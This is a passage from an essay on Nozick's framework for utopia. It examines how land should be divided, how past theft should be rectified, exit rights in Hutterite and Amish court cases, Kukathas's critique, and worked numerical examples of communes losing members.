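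The herders in the valley would have a stronger complaint. The early socialist Charles Fourier argued that civilisation had deprived people of liberties, including the liberty to pasture animals, and that society should guarantee everyone a minimum income in return. Nozick replies in a footnote that this goes too far, because compensation is due only to people whom civilisation left worse off overall. The herders may well be among them. But money would compensate them only if it could buy another place where they could live as they do now, and their rites depend on this valley.

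### Does Nozick have a theory of property?

*Does Nozick have a theory of property rights?* (2011), a chapter by the legal scholar Barbara Fried, opens with a passage in which Nozick denies that anyone has a right to something that requires the use of other people's property. Rights over particular things, he writes, "fill the space of rights". If he is correct, the northerners' titles leave no room for a general right to land on which to found a community. But we can't tell who holds which rights over particular things until we know how people acquire them, and Nozick doesn't say.

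His defenders admit the gap. Mack, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Nozick, calls it a serious problem, and adds that Nozick never explains why acquiring something in the right way should give anyone a title to it. But Mack does defend Nozick against Cohen, who misread him as saying that any transfer free of injustice is just. Suppose your rolling pin rolls downhill into my kitchen and I honestly mistake it for the one I lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, so on Cohen's reading the pin is now mine. Mack replies that for Nozick a transfer must also be of a kind that conveys ownership, and an accident isn't. This reply is convincing, but it makes the northerners' position harder to defend, because they can't establish their title just by showing that they did nothing wrong.

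Mack also suggests that custom might settle some of the details by selecting among several morally acceptable ways of acquiring things. This could work in a society with shared customs, but it works less well in the valley, where the herders recognise long use by a people and the owners of the strip recognise registered deeds.

Fried's second objection concerns the price of land rather than the title to it. According to *“Wilt Chamberlain Revisited” Revisited* (*Libertarian Papers*, 2015), she argues that owners have a right to the physical things they own, but not to the "surplus value" that comes from scarcity. On the island, a northerner can charge 30 for a plot he has never touched, only because the southerners have no other land to go to. The article replies that Fried's conclusion doesn't follow from the principles she accepts from Locke and Nozick. It also argues that Nozick's weak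 proviso is more plausible than the strict one and closer to what Locke meant.

Rent is useful even if the owner did nothing to earn it, because paying it encourages people to leave land for those who value it more. This benefit comes from people paying the rent, so it doesn't justify letting the northerner keep it.

### Undoing past theft

While the proviso covers land that nobody owned when someone took it, rectification covers land that someone took from its owners. Suppose the northerners' grandparents seized thirty plots from the southerners' grandparents. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that rectification moves people towards the holdings they would have had if everyone had acted justly. If the southerners would have kept all thirty plots, they should now have forty and the northerners sixty. The southern community could then settle forty of its members instead of ten.

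But the grandparents might have sold twenty of the plots in a bad year. Their descendants should then get only ten back, along with whatever the family would still have from the sale. If there was no theft and the southerners just arrived late, they get nothing from rectification.

Nozick knows that nobody could trace most such histories, so he offers a rough substitute. If victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would have been, and the worst-off group is the most likely to include descendants of the worst-treated victims, he suggests that the best rule of thumb might be to make whatever group ends up worst off as well off as possible. He adds that this rule may well be implausible, and it closely resembles Rawls's difference principle, which he attacks in the same chapter. He also concedes that past injustices might be great enough to justify a more extensive state in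 the short run.

The rule would help the southerners without anyone having to prove a theft. But it would also help latecomers whom nobody had wronged, and it would do nothing for a robbed family that had since grown rich. A state could reduce these errors by returning land where records show who lost it, and using the rule only where they don't. The state would then need courts to hear claims about events from generations ago, and taxes to pay those who win.

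Some libertarians favor less rectification. Jan Narveson grants in the Mises Institute's *The Problem Stated* that rectification would be very difficult in many cases. Mack thinks that only people who are worse off now because of a past injustice have a claim, and only against people who now benefit from it. He suggests that perhaps we should leave past injustices unrectified where we lack the information to apply such a principle. This avoids punishing people for crimes their ancestors may never have committed, but it also means that when records are missing, the land stays with whoever holds it now, even if it was stolen.

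Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) complains that Nozick imagines someone discovering a principle of rectification, then forgets about it and treats existing private property as justly acquired, but doesn't treat people's rights to Social Security or public education the same way. The first complaint is a little unfair, given Nozick's rule of thumb and his concession about a larger state. But it fits Part III well, because Nozick invites people there to buy land and start communities before anyone has settled the old claims.

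### Choosing from where you stand

Peter Singer objected that the framework takes too little account of the historical circumstances in which people make their choices. Bader replies that this criticism assumes an external standard for judging people's preferences, which the utopian argument doesn't use. On Bader's view, if the southerners have come to enjoy working for the northerners, it isn't Singer's place to say they shouldn't.

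This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the southerners want the wrong things. But history also affects what people can get. The forty southerners without plots want to live in a different community and may be unable to afford it. Bader doesn't count a community as utopian for members who stay only because moving costs too much. So by his own standard, the distribution of land can keep forty people out of utopia without changing anyone's preferences.

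Wolff expects this disadvantage to affect which kinds of community survive. Every community must hold land, as a group or through its members, and he thinks communities will compete to survive as firms do. He predicts those with the most purchasing power will generally win. If so, a way of life could disappear because its first followers were poor, even if more people wanted to live that way than any other way.

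### Three other ways to divide the island

The obvious alternative to existing titles is to divide the land equally, with one plot for each islander. The two communities then have fifty plots each, and nobody has to pay rent.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed an auction instead. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who receive equal numbers of clamshells and use them to bid for everything there. The division is fair if nobody ends up preferring someone else's bundle of goods to their own. If a hundred people each want one of a hundred identical plots, the auction also gives everyone a plot.

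Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka offer a third answer, which they and Peter Vallentyne defend in *Why Left-Libertarianism Isn't Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, a reply to Fried. They agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but deny that being the first to claim or work on a natural resource is enough to own it fully. In Steiner's version, owners pay the value of their natural resources into a fund, and everyone receives an equal share.

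Suppose each plot would rent for 30 a year without improvements. The northerners pay in 2,700 for their ninety plots and the southerners 300 for their ten, and each group gets 1,500 back. The southerners therefore gain 1,200, exactly what they need to rent forty plots at 30. If the rent rises to 50, their gain rises to 2,000, which is again enough to rent forty plots. The northerners no longer profit from the southerners' attachment to their community.

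All three rules let both communities settle all their members, whereas the existing titles leave forty southerners dependent on the northerners. So there is a good case against the existing titles even if we can't decide which rule should replace them.

The rules give different results when communities need different amounts of land. Suppose the northerners are herders who need a plot and a half each, and the southerners are gardeners who need half a plot each. The island still has exactly enough land, with 75 plots for the herders and 25 for the gardeners. Equal division gives the herders only 50 plots, enough for 33 of them. They have to buy the other 25 from the gardeners, who can now demand a high price, as the northerners could before.

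The auction does better, at least at first, but it favours people who want things that few others want. Suppose each person gets 100 clamshells, the gardeners buy half a plot each and spend the rest on tools, and the herders spend everything on land. The price of a plot settles at about 67 clamshells, because at that price the herders' 5,000 clamshells buy the 75 plots that the gardeners don't want. But if each gardener decides she wants a whole plot, the price rises to 100 and each herder can afford only one. The herders' needs haven't changed, but they can no longer meet them because their neighbours now want more land.

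The auction also favours people who want small pieces. Dworkin lets any bidder ask the auctioneer to divide a lot, including a piece of land. The herders could keep the valley whole only by winning every part that other bidders had split it into.

Left-libertarian shares favour people who use little land or land that nobody else wants. If each plot rents for 30 a year, herders with 75 of the island's plots would owe the gardeners 750 a year. If a road builder were willing to pay ten times as much for the herders' plots, the herders would owe far more, although they used the land exactly as before. Under Nozick's rules, herders with good titles could ignore the road builder indefinitely. So a more egalitarian rule might be worse for one of the communities that Nozick's critics most want to protect.

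Otsuka instead thinks people should get enough natural resources to have equally good opportunities for welfare, so someone with a disability might receive more land than someone without one. Whether the herders would get more depends on whether we regard their need for land as a disadvantage or as a taste they should be held responsible for. The herders see it as neither, because they consider the valley part of who they are.

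Even fair shares of land might not be enough. If the northerners own the only mill, the southerners may be able to grow wheat but not make a living from it. Dworkin's auction covers everything on his island, while Steiner's fund covers only natural resources. Nozick suggests estimating how much of all income comes from land and raw materials rather than human effort. The smaller that share, the less a left-libertarian fund would do for a community that starts with no machines or savings.

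### Would a fairer start be a neutral one?

With fairer starting shares, the framework would treat communities much more equally, because people's chance to found one would depend less on what their grandparents owned or stole. But fairer shares would not settle the dispute about neutrality, because choosing among the three rules means deciding who should bear the burden of a way of life that needs a lot of land, and herders and gardeners will disagree about that.

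All the rules also treat land as something to divide among individuals or price for them. A people who believe their ancestors entrusted the valley to them, and that nobody may sell any of it, would have to accept shares in land they consider indivisible. They can pool their shares, but the rules give them no extra land for doing so.

The disagreement is narrower than it was under existing titles, since everybody now starts with something. Nozick's best reply is that it would soon widen again. In his most famous example, people start with whatever distribution of money the reader thinks is just. A million of them then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. They all paid willingly, with money that was justly theirs, so Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust. Similarly, if the islanders start with one plot each and ten southerners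 sell theirs to the northerners, the sellers have little reason to complain about the result.

This suggests a compromise in which the land is divided fairly once and the minimal state then enforces whatever people agree to. The southerners would have a real chance to found their community, and Nozick would have to accept only the initial redistribution. But the children of people who sell their land would own nothing, although they never sold anything. To protect them, the state would have to keep redistributing, as left-libertarians want, and it would no longer be minimal.

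Redistributing to children would raise a new question of neutrality. Suppose the southerners have large families and number a hundred after a generation, while the northerners still number fifty. If everyone alive has an equal claim, the southerners' share rises from 50 plots to about 67, and the northerners lose 17 because their neighbours chose to have more children. If children get only what their parents leave them, each southerner has half a plot, too little to live as their parents did. Equal division therefore favours communities that value large families, while inheritance, which is Nozick's rule, favours communities that don't.

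## What must the central authority enforce?

Somebody has to enforce whichever rule divides the land. *A Framework for Utopia* assigns this work to the central authority that protects each community's "persons or assets" from the others and secures the right to leave. Nozick also wants it to settle disputes that communities can't settle peacefully. He says little about how to control such a strong body, because he has nothing to add to what others have written about federations and checks and balances.

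Nozick insists that the framework must stay voluntary forever, even if people later want one that excludes certain ways of life. He asks whether this repeats the mistake of utopians who fix society's pattern in advance, and answers that the rigidity is acceptable because it is so general. People may still bind themselves by contract. If everybody did so, the framework would stop operating only until the next generation came of age, because there are some things that "no one may choose for another".

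The authority therefore has to know who has bound himself, to what, and whether he was old enough to do it.

### Who has seized whom?

Protecting assets requires the account of ownership that Part III lacks. Protecting persons also requires deciding who may choose their own community. Suppose a fifteen-year-old runs away from a strict religious village and a family in the next town takes her in. The villagers say the town has taken their daughter, and if her father brings her back by force, the town says he has seized her. The authority can't prevent the seizure until it decides whether she is old enough to choose.

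Disputes over property between communities raise a similar difficulty. A member of an income-sharing commune sells the commune's tractor to a man in the next town. The commune wants it back because its rules don't allow a single member to sell anything, but the town's rules let a buyer who pays an honest price in good faith keep what he bought. Nozick wants the authority to settle such conflicts "in some reasonable fashion", but either decision applies one community's law to someone from the other.

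Nozick admits that the right to leave will need complicated principles. A community may have paid for a member's education after he agreed to use his skills there, or he may be abandoning family obligations or escaping a punishment. Suppose a commune spends 60,000 on training a vet, who promises ten years' work and leaves after four. She might owe nothing, or 36,000 for the six missing years, or much more if she is expensive to replace. If she owes nothing, communities have less reason to train anyone, but if she owes whatever the contract says, a community can set a sum that nobody could pay.

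A minimal state could try to avoid the choice by enforcing whatever the vet signed, but libertarians disagree about which contracts bind. Nozick, as we saw, would let a person sell himself into slavery. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas suggests in a note to *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009) that nobody may be forced to do what he promised, so someone who sold himself could always leave, though he would owe compensation. If the vet had signed away her right to leave, the state could force her back to the surgery under Nozick's rule, but could only make her pay compensation under Kukathas's.

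Deciding when to help a community punish someone is no easier. If a thief runs away from his village, most people would expect the authority to send him back. But if the fugitive is a blasphemer who agreed to the village's rule against blasphemy when he joined, the village's contract with him is as valid as its contract with the thief. An authority that returns only the thief is judging which communities' laws deserve outside help.

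### Leaving with nothing

Hutterites are pacifist Christians who farm in colonies and hold their property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), expelled members of the Interlake Colony in Manitoba asked for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the claim because it treated the colony as an arm of the church, not as a partnership whose members could withdraw their share. *The Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer*, by the legal research company Alexi, quotes a judge in a later dispute who used the expelled members' claim to distinguish the two cases.

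Suppose a colony has a hundred members and assets worth 10 million, so an equal share is 100,000. If five people left with their shares, they would take 500,000, and the assets per remaining member would be unchanged. But most of the 10 million would be land, barns and machinery, so the colony might have to sell fields to pay them. Someone who joined last month could also leave with as much as someone who had worked there for forty years. More fundamentally, each member would own a share he could cash in, and Hutterites join together to give up that kind of individual property.

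The actual ruling protects common ownership and puts the whole cost on the person who leaves. A man who loses his faith at fifty has no savings and no house, and may decide to stay and keep quiet. A court could compromise by ordering a resettlement payment of 10,000 for each person who leaves, which would cost the colony 50,000 for the same five departures. The court would then have to decide how much help a person needs to start again, and why the colony should provide it.

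Nozick's theory of property seems to favour the colony, since people who join agree to hold nothing of their own. That argument is convincing for a convert who brings his savings and knows what he is giving up, but less so for someone who grew up in the colony. He had no property to give up when he joined, and his alternative was to leave with nothing.

A second case shows that even a rule about fair procedure can conflict with a community's beliefs. The elders of the Hutterian Brethren Church expelled a man named Hofer and several of his relatives, who refused to leave. Christianity Today's *Hutterites Use Courts against Dissident* (1990) reports that the church then took the unprecedented step of asking a secular court to enforce the expulsion. A Manitoba judge ordered the dissidents out. The dissidents won permission to stay until their appeal, but had to keep away from several buildings,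 including the dining hall.

The case reached the Supreme Court of Canada as *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992). The colony believed that Hofer had removed himself from membership and that three members who supported him had automatically done the same, so it had no need to hold a meeting about them. According to Alexi's *The courts may not intervene in religious matters*, the majority held that courts must stay out of purely doctrinal questions but may step in when property or civil rights are at stake. It refused to enforce the expulsion because the colony hadn't given the members proper notice. This is a modest requirement, and most people would want it before losing their home. But it made the church warn the men before expelling them, even though the church believed they had already left.

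### Which legal forms exist?

The outcome of *Hofer v. Hofer* depended partly on how the law classified the colony. If it had been an ordinary partnership, its former members would have had a much better claim to a share. Dagan, in *The Utopian Promise of Private Law* (2016), argues that such categories matter so much that Nozick's ideal needs a different kind of law from the one he gives it.

Hanoch Dagan, a legal scholar at Tel Aviv University, finds the framework for utopias "captivating" and thinks it counts against libertarianism. Nozick treats property as an owner's control over a thing, and contract as whatever the parties agree to. Dagan replies that, besides choosing a community to live in, people decide whether to marry or cohabit, work as employees or contractors, and run a business alone or with partners. They may also belong to several groups that have little in common.

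Many of these choices depend on rules that people couldn't easily write for themselves. Partners can't foresee every way one might exploit another, and fear of exploitation may stop them from cooperating at all. Background rules that suit the relationship make trust less risky. People may also never think of an arrangement that the law hasn't named. Dagan concludes that the state should actively offer several distinct forms of property and contract in each major area of life, which he calls structural pluralism.

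Dagan notes that separating a group's assets from its members' is almost impossible without legal intervention, and this applies directly to communes. Suppose a hundred families pool their savings, and a bank wants to take one indebted father's hundredth of the fund. The families can agree among themselves that the fund isn't his, but the bank never signed that agreement. They could ask every future creditor to sign away its claim, but that would be hopeless in practice.

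A libertarian could reply that owners may put their property into a trust, a power that the covenants and trusts protecting a territory already require. Once the father has given away his savings, the bank can't claim them any more than it could claim a watch he had sold. This reply works for the example if the law recognises trusts and courts can tell an honest gift from an attempt to dodge a debt. Someone still has to decide what a trust is and whom it binds, and Dagan is right that the members can't settle this by consent among themselves. But a state could supply a good set of legal forms cheaply and without much redistribution.

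Dagan goes further by counting fair-housing rules, which limit an owner's power to turn people away, as part of property law itself rather than interference with it. He also wants people to be able to move freely between the different forms. His proposals would have helped the Arab couple whom Katzir turned away, but they might also force a monastery or a closed Hasidic village to admit people it doesn't want. Dagan's law offers more ways to cooperate than Nozick's, but it gives less protection to communities that depend on exclusion.

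### What must children know?

The rules about joining and leaving assume that members are adults who could have chosen otherwise. Nozick says that someone must somehow ensure that children learn about "the range of alternatives in the world". He then points out that a community may think it important for its young people not to know about a sexually free community a hundred miles away, but he doesn't say which concern should take precedence.

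His requirement is hard to fit into a minimal state. Parents who tell their daughter nothing about the outside world may do so without using force, stealing or breaking a contract. If she has a claim to know more, somebody has to teach her and somebody has to pay for it. Nozick could argue that the authority need only refuse to enforce membership vows made by people whom their community kept ignorant. That would give communities a reason to inform their children without the authority having to send in teachers. But it wouldn't help a woman who never tries to leave because she doesn't know there is anywhere to go.

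In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court had to decide how much schooling a community could refuse. Wisconsin required children to attend a public or private school until they were 16, according to Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Two Old Order Amish fathers and one from the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church stopped sending their children at 14 and 15. The Court exempted the children. It described the law's effect on Amish religious practice as "not only severe, but inescapable", according to the National Constitution Center's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*.

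The judges disagreed about how much this mattered to the children. The encyclopedia article *Wisconsin v. Yoder* reports that the majority found no evidence that young people who left the Amish without two more years of school would burden society, since they had learned practical work. Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, adds that Justice White noted how many Amish children did leave as adults and had to make their way like everyone else. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the children's own wishes should decide. Justice Stewart answered that nothing in the record showed that the children's beliefs differed from their parents'.

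The majority's finding addresses the concern that taxpayers would have to support people who leave the Amish, but the framework needs a higher standard. Someone who can run a farm can support herself outside the community, yet she may find it very hard to become a nurse. Douglas's proposal gives more weight to the child's own wishes, but it would require a 14-year-old girl to state them in court while she still lives with her parents, and her answer would depend on an upbringing that gave her little else to compare with Amish life.

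Under the ruling, the Amish kept their teenagers out of high school, and those who later left took fewer qualifications with them. If Wisconsin had won, the parents would have had to obey the law or face penalties. Their children would have learned more about other occupations and probably met more outsiders. The community might have lost more of them, though it could have opened its own high schools, since the law accepted private ones. It might also have moved to a state with a different law. A community in Nozick's framework couldn't do that if the central authority set one rule for everybody.

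The authority has options besides high school. It could give every 18-year-old a booklet about other communities, which would affect the Amish very little but wouldn't equip anyone to live elsewhere. It could require each child to spend a month in another town, or several years in a school with children from many communities. As the requirement grows, leaving becomes more realistic, and parents have less chance of passing on the life they value. Requiring nothing would not be neutral either, because it would leave the decision to the parents.

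### An archipelago without a ruler

In *E pluribus plurum*, Kukathas (2012) argues that a state with these powers would undermine the variety it was supposed to protect. Once the state guarantees exit, it must decide how easy exit should be, and its decision applies to every community. Kukathas concludes that "the state will never be merely a framework" (quoted in Friedman, *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*), but will offer people its own way of life and can use force to reshape society in its own interests.

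Kukathas's alternative, in *The Liberal Archipelago*, is a society of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* acknowledges how bad this could be. It compares a Federation of Liberty, where libertarians use force only in self-defence, with a Union of Liberty, where every community must respect its members' liberty unless they have agreed to give it up.

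Kukathas thinks the Hutterites might be illegal in the Union, because they limit property and worship and don't teach their members that they have a right to reject the colony. The Federation would tolerate both the Hutterites and slaveholders. Anyone could shelter a runaway slave, and nobody would have to send him back. But outsiders couldn't force their way into a community to ask who else wanted to leave, and the community could block their broadcasts.

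He still prefers the Federation. The Union needs a court with the last word on what liberty means, and powerful groups would probably capture that court. He adds that defenders of a single authority can't promise it will protect freedom, since the American constitution, which he considers the most libertarian the world has known, accepted slavery.

Jan Narveson, another libertarian philosopher, replies in *Discussion* (2009) that the choice isn't real. If a woman wants to leave a community that holds her by force, her neighbours may help her escape, because they are defending her, not attacking anyone. If she accepts the community's rules, nobody is coercing her. Narveson allows that weakness may keep others from helping her, but says this doesn't give her captors a right to hold her. He treats children as a special case in which parents have considerable authority.

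Narveson's reply works for adults who can say what they want, but not for someone who has never heard of the alternatives or whom nobody outside can reach. Suppose armed neighbours arrive to rescue a woman whose family insists she is content. Under Nozick's framework, a court can hear both sides. In Kukathas's Federation, the neighbours must stay out unless she has asked for them. Narveson would let them in if she is a captive, but without a court, they and her family may have to settle by force whether she is one.

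Friedman defends Nozick by arguing that Kukathas has criticised existing governments, which may abuse their power, while Nozick describes an ideal state that people could create step by step without violating anyone's rights. Friedman asks what moral ground anarchists would have for undoing a state created this way. He also says that he knows of no territory where anarchy has protected rights, and that where anarchy exists it is violent.

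The point about actual anarchies is a serious problem for Kukathas. But the story about how a state could arise comes from Part I, so Part III can't rely on it and remain an independent argument. And the objection about exit doesn't assume corrupt officials, since even honest judges would have to decide whether the vet owes 36,000 and whether a Hutterite gets a share.

Kukathas doesn't avoid moral judgements either. A slaveholding community would say that whoever shelters a runaway has stolen its property. The Federation rejects this claim because it recognises only individuals as having rights. It therefore applies a libertarian standard to people who don't accept one, even though it has no supreme court to enforce that standard.

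### Paying for protection

Kukathas also objects to the cost, because he thinks taxes might destroy communities that don't produce a "significant surplus". The kind of tax matters as well as the amount. A tax on each person is hard on monks who sell very little, and a tax on land is hard on herders. An income tax requires officials to decide who earns a commune's income. Canadian officials once assessed Hutterites as if each were entitled to a share of the colony's profits, even though a member who left couldn't take a share with him. The Hutterites fought the assessments in court.

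Pacifists may be able to pay taxes but unwilling to fund armed police. The authority could promise to spend their taxes only on courts. But if it spends 1 million on courts and 4 million on police, and pacifists contribute 50,000 to the courts, the authority can move 50,000 of other people's money from the courts to the police. The promise might satisfy a pacifist who cares only about what her own money buys, but not one who wants to avoid supporting force at all.

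The elders who took Hofer to court show that pacifists may want the enforcement that police provide. Without the threat of force behind a judge's order, the church would have had to go on living beside the people it had expelled. A stricter pacifist community could accept this and try persuasion, but it would then have less control over its membership than its neighbours have over theirs.

The central authority could also let objectors pay nothing, since Nozick's minimal state already protects some people free of charge. If a hundred communities share a bill of 5 million equally, each pays 50,000. If forty refuse on grounds of conscience, the other sixty each pay about 83,000, and the poorest of them may be tempted to claim objections they don't hold.

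An exemption would help pacifists more than anarchists. Mack's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia Individualist Anarchism vs. Minimal State* recounts a conversation in the late 1960s between Nozick and Murray Rothbard, an anarchist who thought that even a minimal state violates the rights it is meant to protect. Rothbard objected both to taxation and to a state's claim to a monopoly. Even if an anarchist village paid nothing, the central authority could still forbid it to punish outsiders by its own methods, and could enter if a member asked for help to leave. Nozick could reply that people who oppose domination should welcome that help. Many anarchists would, but they would still deny that one body may decide for everyone when a rescue is justified.

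## Does easy exit work against ways of life that depend on commitment?

In Nozick's framework, the right to leave frees people whose communities hold them by force and also determines which communities last. To pass through Nozick's filter, a community must "win and hold the voluntary adherence of its members". Nozick expects people to abandon some communities, while others struggle along, split, or do so well that people copy them elsewhere.

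Nozick thinks the surviving communities should get better over time. As communities improve, people have better ideas for new ones and reject patterns they would once have accepted. They can also return to a pattern an earlier generation gave up, because they have records of it, whereas evolution can't easily bring back a lost mutation. He even claims that the framework is the best way to keep a good society stable once people have found it, though he says he has no room to argue for this.

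Nozick says that the results of any filter depend on which candidates go in and which qualities the filter selects against. His own filter selects against communities that their members would rather leave. This seems fair to a community that has to please people from one year to the next, but less obviously fair to one whose benefits depend on people staying when they could do better elsewhere.

### A commune of ten

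Peter Singer doubted that a community could redistribute a great deal and survive if its rich members were free to leave. Suppose ten people pool what they produce and share it equally. Five produce 120 a year each and five produce 80, so everyone receives 100. Each also values living in the commune at 15 a year, for a total of 115. Anyone who leaves keeps what he produces, so the five high producers leave to get 120 each. The other five then have 80 each, or 95 with the value of membership. The high producers would have stayed if they had valued membership at more than 20 a year.

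| | Each high producer | Each low producer | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays and shares equally | 115 | 115 | 1,150 |
| The high producers leave | 120 | 95 | 1,075 |
| Everyone stays, with pay of 106 and 94 | 121 | 109 | 1,150 |

The leavers gain 5 each and the others lose 20 each. Now suppose that leaving sets people back the equivalent of 10 a year, because they have to move house and learn a new trade. A high producer would then get only 110 outside, so he stays, and all ten keep their 115. The commune now survives, although it is only as good to live in as before and nobody loses the 10.

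The commune could also survive by giving up equal shares. If it paid the high producers 106 and the low producers 94, everybody would be better off than after a split. For people who joined for the company, this is a sensible compromise. But people who joined because they wanted to live as equals will value the commune less once it pays some members more. If membership with unequal pay were worth only 6 to them, the high producers would need 114 to stay. That would leave the low producers with 86, or 92 counting the value of membership, and they would do better to let the high producers leave and share equally among themselves.

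Departures can also lead to more departures. Imagine ten members who produce 145, 135, 125 and so on down to 55. The average is again 100, so the top three leave. The average falls to 85, and the members who produce 115 and 105 leave too. It then falls to 75, and the member who produces 95 leaves, so four people remain. Of the six who left, only the first three would have gained by leaving when the commune had ten members.

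Exit costs would have slowed this down, but they can also protect exploitation. If leaving the first commune cost 50 instead of 10, a high producer could get only 70 outside. The others could cut his pay to 56 and he would still stay, because his pay and membership together would be worth 71 to him. A Hutterite who leaves with nothing, as the ruling in *Hofer v. Hofer* allows, may face a cost of this size. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a commune's members stay out of devotion or because they can't afford to leave.

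### Leaving or complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse: people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Nozick's filter allows both, but Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about education may be the first to move their children, and they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman thought that loyalty could help by keeping such people long enough for them to try to improve things.

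Being able to leave can also make other people listen, but it helps some members much more than others. The high producers in the commune can ask for 106 because they have somewhere better to go, while the low producers would get only 80 outside and so can't credibly threaten to leave. Communities under the framework therefore have a reason to adopt rules that suit their most mobile members, who will often be young, healthy and skilled. A community devoted to caring for its old and sick has to keep the members who currently need its care least.

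### Why strict groups may do well

*Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) gives a reason to expect that easy exit will not make the most demanding communities disappear first. Iannaccone treats religion as a club good, something that members produce together and that each enjoys more when the others take part more fully. Such groups attract people who want the benefits without doing much of the work. Iannaccone shows that rational members can gain from odd prohibitions and pointless sacrifices, because these discourage people who would contribute little.

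Suppose half the members of a congregation are devout and half are casual. The devout give ten hours a week and the casual members two, an average of six. Each hour of that average is worth 5 to a devout member and 1 to a casual one, so a devout member gets 30 from belonging and a casual member gets 6. The congregation then introduces a dress code that makes every member 15 worse off through lost jobs and friendships. The casual members leave, since even a wholly devout congregation would be worth only 10 to them. The average rises to ten hours, so each devout member now gets 50, or 35 after subtracting the 15 lost to the dress code. That is 5 more than before, although the clothes themselves benefit nobody. The clothes may also make members less welcome elsewhere, which gives them another reason to spend their evenings with the congregation.

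A commune can use the same method. If the ten members each valued living there at 25 instead of 15, the high producers would get 125 by staying and have no reason to leave, even if leaving were free. A commune that made joining unpleasant enough might end up with members who value it this much. Easy exit may therefore be harder on moderate communities than on strict ones, because a moderate community asks people to share a good deal without first testing how much they value living there.

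This counts in the framework's favour, since communities under it can be as strict as they like. But a dress code screens people who apply to join, not children born to members. It also drives out casual members, who enjoyed the old congregation and did some of its work. And a member who has worn unusual clothes and had few outside friends for thirty years may stay because no other group would accept him.

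### Promising to stay

A more direct solution is for members to promise not to leave. Suppose that when the ten people found their commune, none knows who will produce 120 and who 80. If everyone may leave freely, each founder has an even chance of getting 120 or 95, which averages 107.5. If everyone has to stay, each gets 115 for certain. All ten therefore have a reason to sign a contract that makes leaving expensive.

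The contract could charge a fee for leaving instead of forbidding it. The first high producer to leave costs the others 20 a year, because he produces 120 and takes out 100. If he had to pay them 20 a year, he would have only 100 outside and would stay. Someone who could earn 140 elsewhere would still be better off leaving and paying the fee. A fee of this size keeps people in the commune only when they would gain less by leaving than the others would lose.

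The contract only works if people sign before they know what they can earn. A woman who already knows she will produce 120 has no financial reason to join on these terms, while someone who knows he will produce 80 is keen to. It works best among the young, who know least about what they are giving up.

Nozick relies on contracts to solve a different problem, which is that communities can change after people have joined. He admits that "don't join" is a better answer than "leave" to someone who dislikes a community, because a person who has spent much of his life there has friends and roots. He remarks that friends of liberty never thought the existence of America made the practices of Czarist Russia legitimate. As a remedy, he considers letting the wider society choose a standard structure for communities. Any community that moved away from it would have to compensate members who objected,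 and those members could use the money to leave. He then decides this is unnecessary, because people can write the same protection into their agreement when they join.

An agreement like this would help a member whose commune votes to abolish equal pay. But a woman who joins a farming commune at twenty probably won't think to specify what it will owe her if it turns into a religious order when she is fifty. A standard set by the wider society would protect her even if she hadn't foreseen the change. The framework also wouldn't give her time to think before joining, since Nozick rules out compulsory waiting periods and information programmes for people joining new communities.

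Some changes also happen without a vote. When the top three producers leave the second commune, the other seven become poorer even though nobody has changed a rule. The agreement could count departures as changes that require compensation, but then the people who leave would have to pay it. This would discourage them from leaving, whereas Nozick hoped compensation would help people leave.

### Which half of the book decides?

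Membership contracts bring out the conflict that Bader finds between the two halves of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. These contracts are enforceable under the theory of rights. But the utopian argument requires a member who would rather be elsewhere to break her contract, because utopia can't exist while she stays.

Bader adds that the utopian argument objects to exit costs only when they keep people in communities they don't think best. This doesn't help the commune, because an exit fee can save it only by keeping in members who would rather leave. The high producer would prefer 120 outside to 115 inside, and only the fee stops him from leaving.

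If the framework enforces the founders' contract, it relies on the theory of rights that Part III was meant to do without. But if it lets members leave without paying, ten people who all want to bind themselves can't do so. This is awkward for Bader's claim that the minimal state leaves room for every preference people have about their own community. A wish to live among people who can't back out is such a preference, but on the utopian argument alone, the framework can accommodate it only until one of them changes her mind.

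The disagreement is clearer in the case of the village that can't survive without its reluctant doctor. Under Nozick's theory of rights, she is free to leave if she has promised nothing, but may be bound to stay if she has signed a ten-year contract. If utopia must be best for each person, she should be free to leave in either case. Counting how many people end up where they want to be favours keeping her in either case, but even that is uncertain, because the villagers might mind moving only slightly while she might be miserable if she stayed. Bader points out that nobody can weigh one person's preferences against another's without moral premises, which the utopian argument was supposed to avoid.

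### Does a failing community have a complaint?

Nozick's defenders can reply that it isn't unfair if a way of life can't keep willing members, because nobody owes a community his life. If a sect shrinks because its members stop believing, this is no more unfair than a restaurant closing because people dislike the food. Making members stay wouldn't preserve what the sect valued either, because they would be practising a religion they no longer believed in.

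The reply is convincing about the sect, but less so about the commune that shrank from ten members to four. Half of those who left had no reason to go until others did, and the four who remained would still prefer the commune they began with. It could fail without any of them ceasing to believe in equal shares. Their complaint is that they would all have promised to stay when they founded the commune, and that unrestricted exit made the promise worthless. They can make this complaint without blaming the people who left first, who may have had every right to go.

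If the framework enforces membership contracts, it answers most of this complaint. People who want a binding community can create one, and those who refuse to sign show that they don't want it enough. This reply is therefore much stronger when Nozick bases it on his theory of rights than when he bases it on the utopian argument.

### Vows and inherited duties

Some goods seem to exist only when leaving isn't a serious option. A monk who vows to stay for life isn't trying out the monastery, and a couple who marry for life promise not to reconsider when one of them falls ill or someone more attractive comes along. If they treated the marriage as people treat communities under Nozick's filter, leaving or modifying it when they found it defective, they would have a different kind of marriage.

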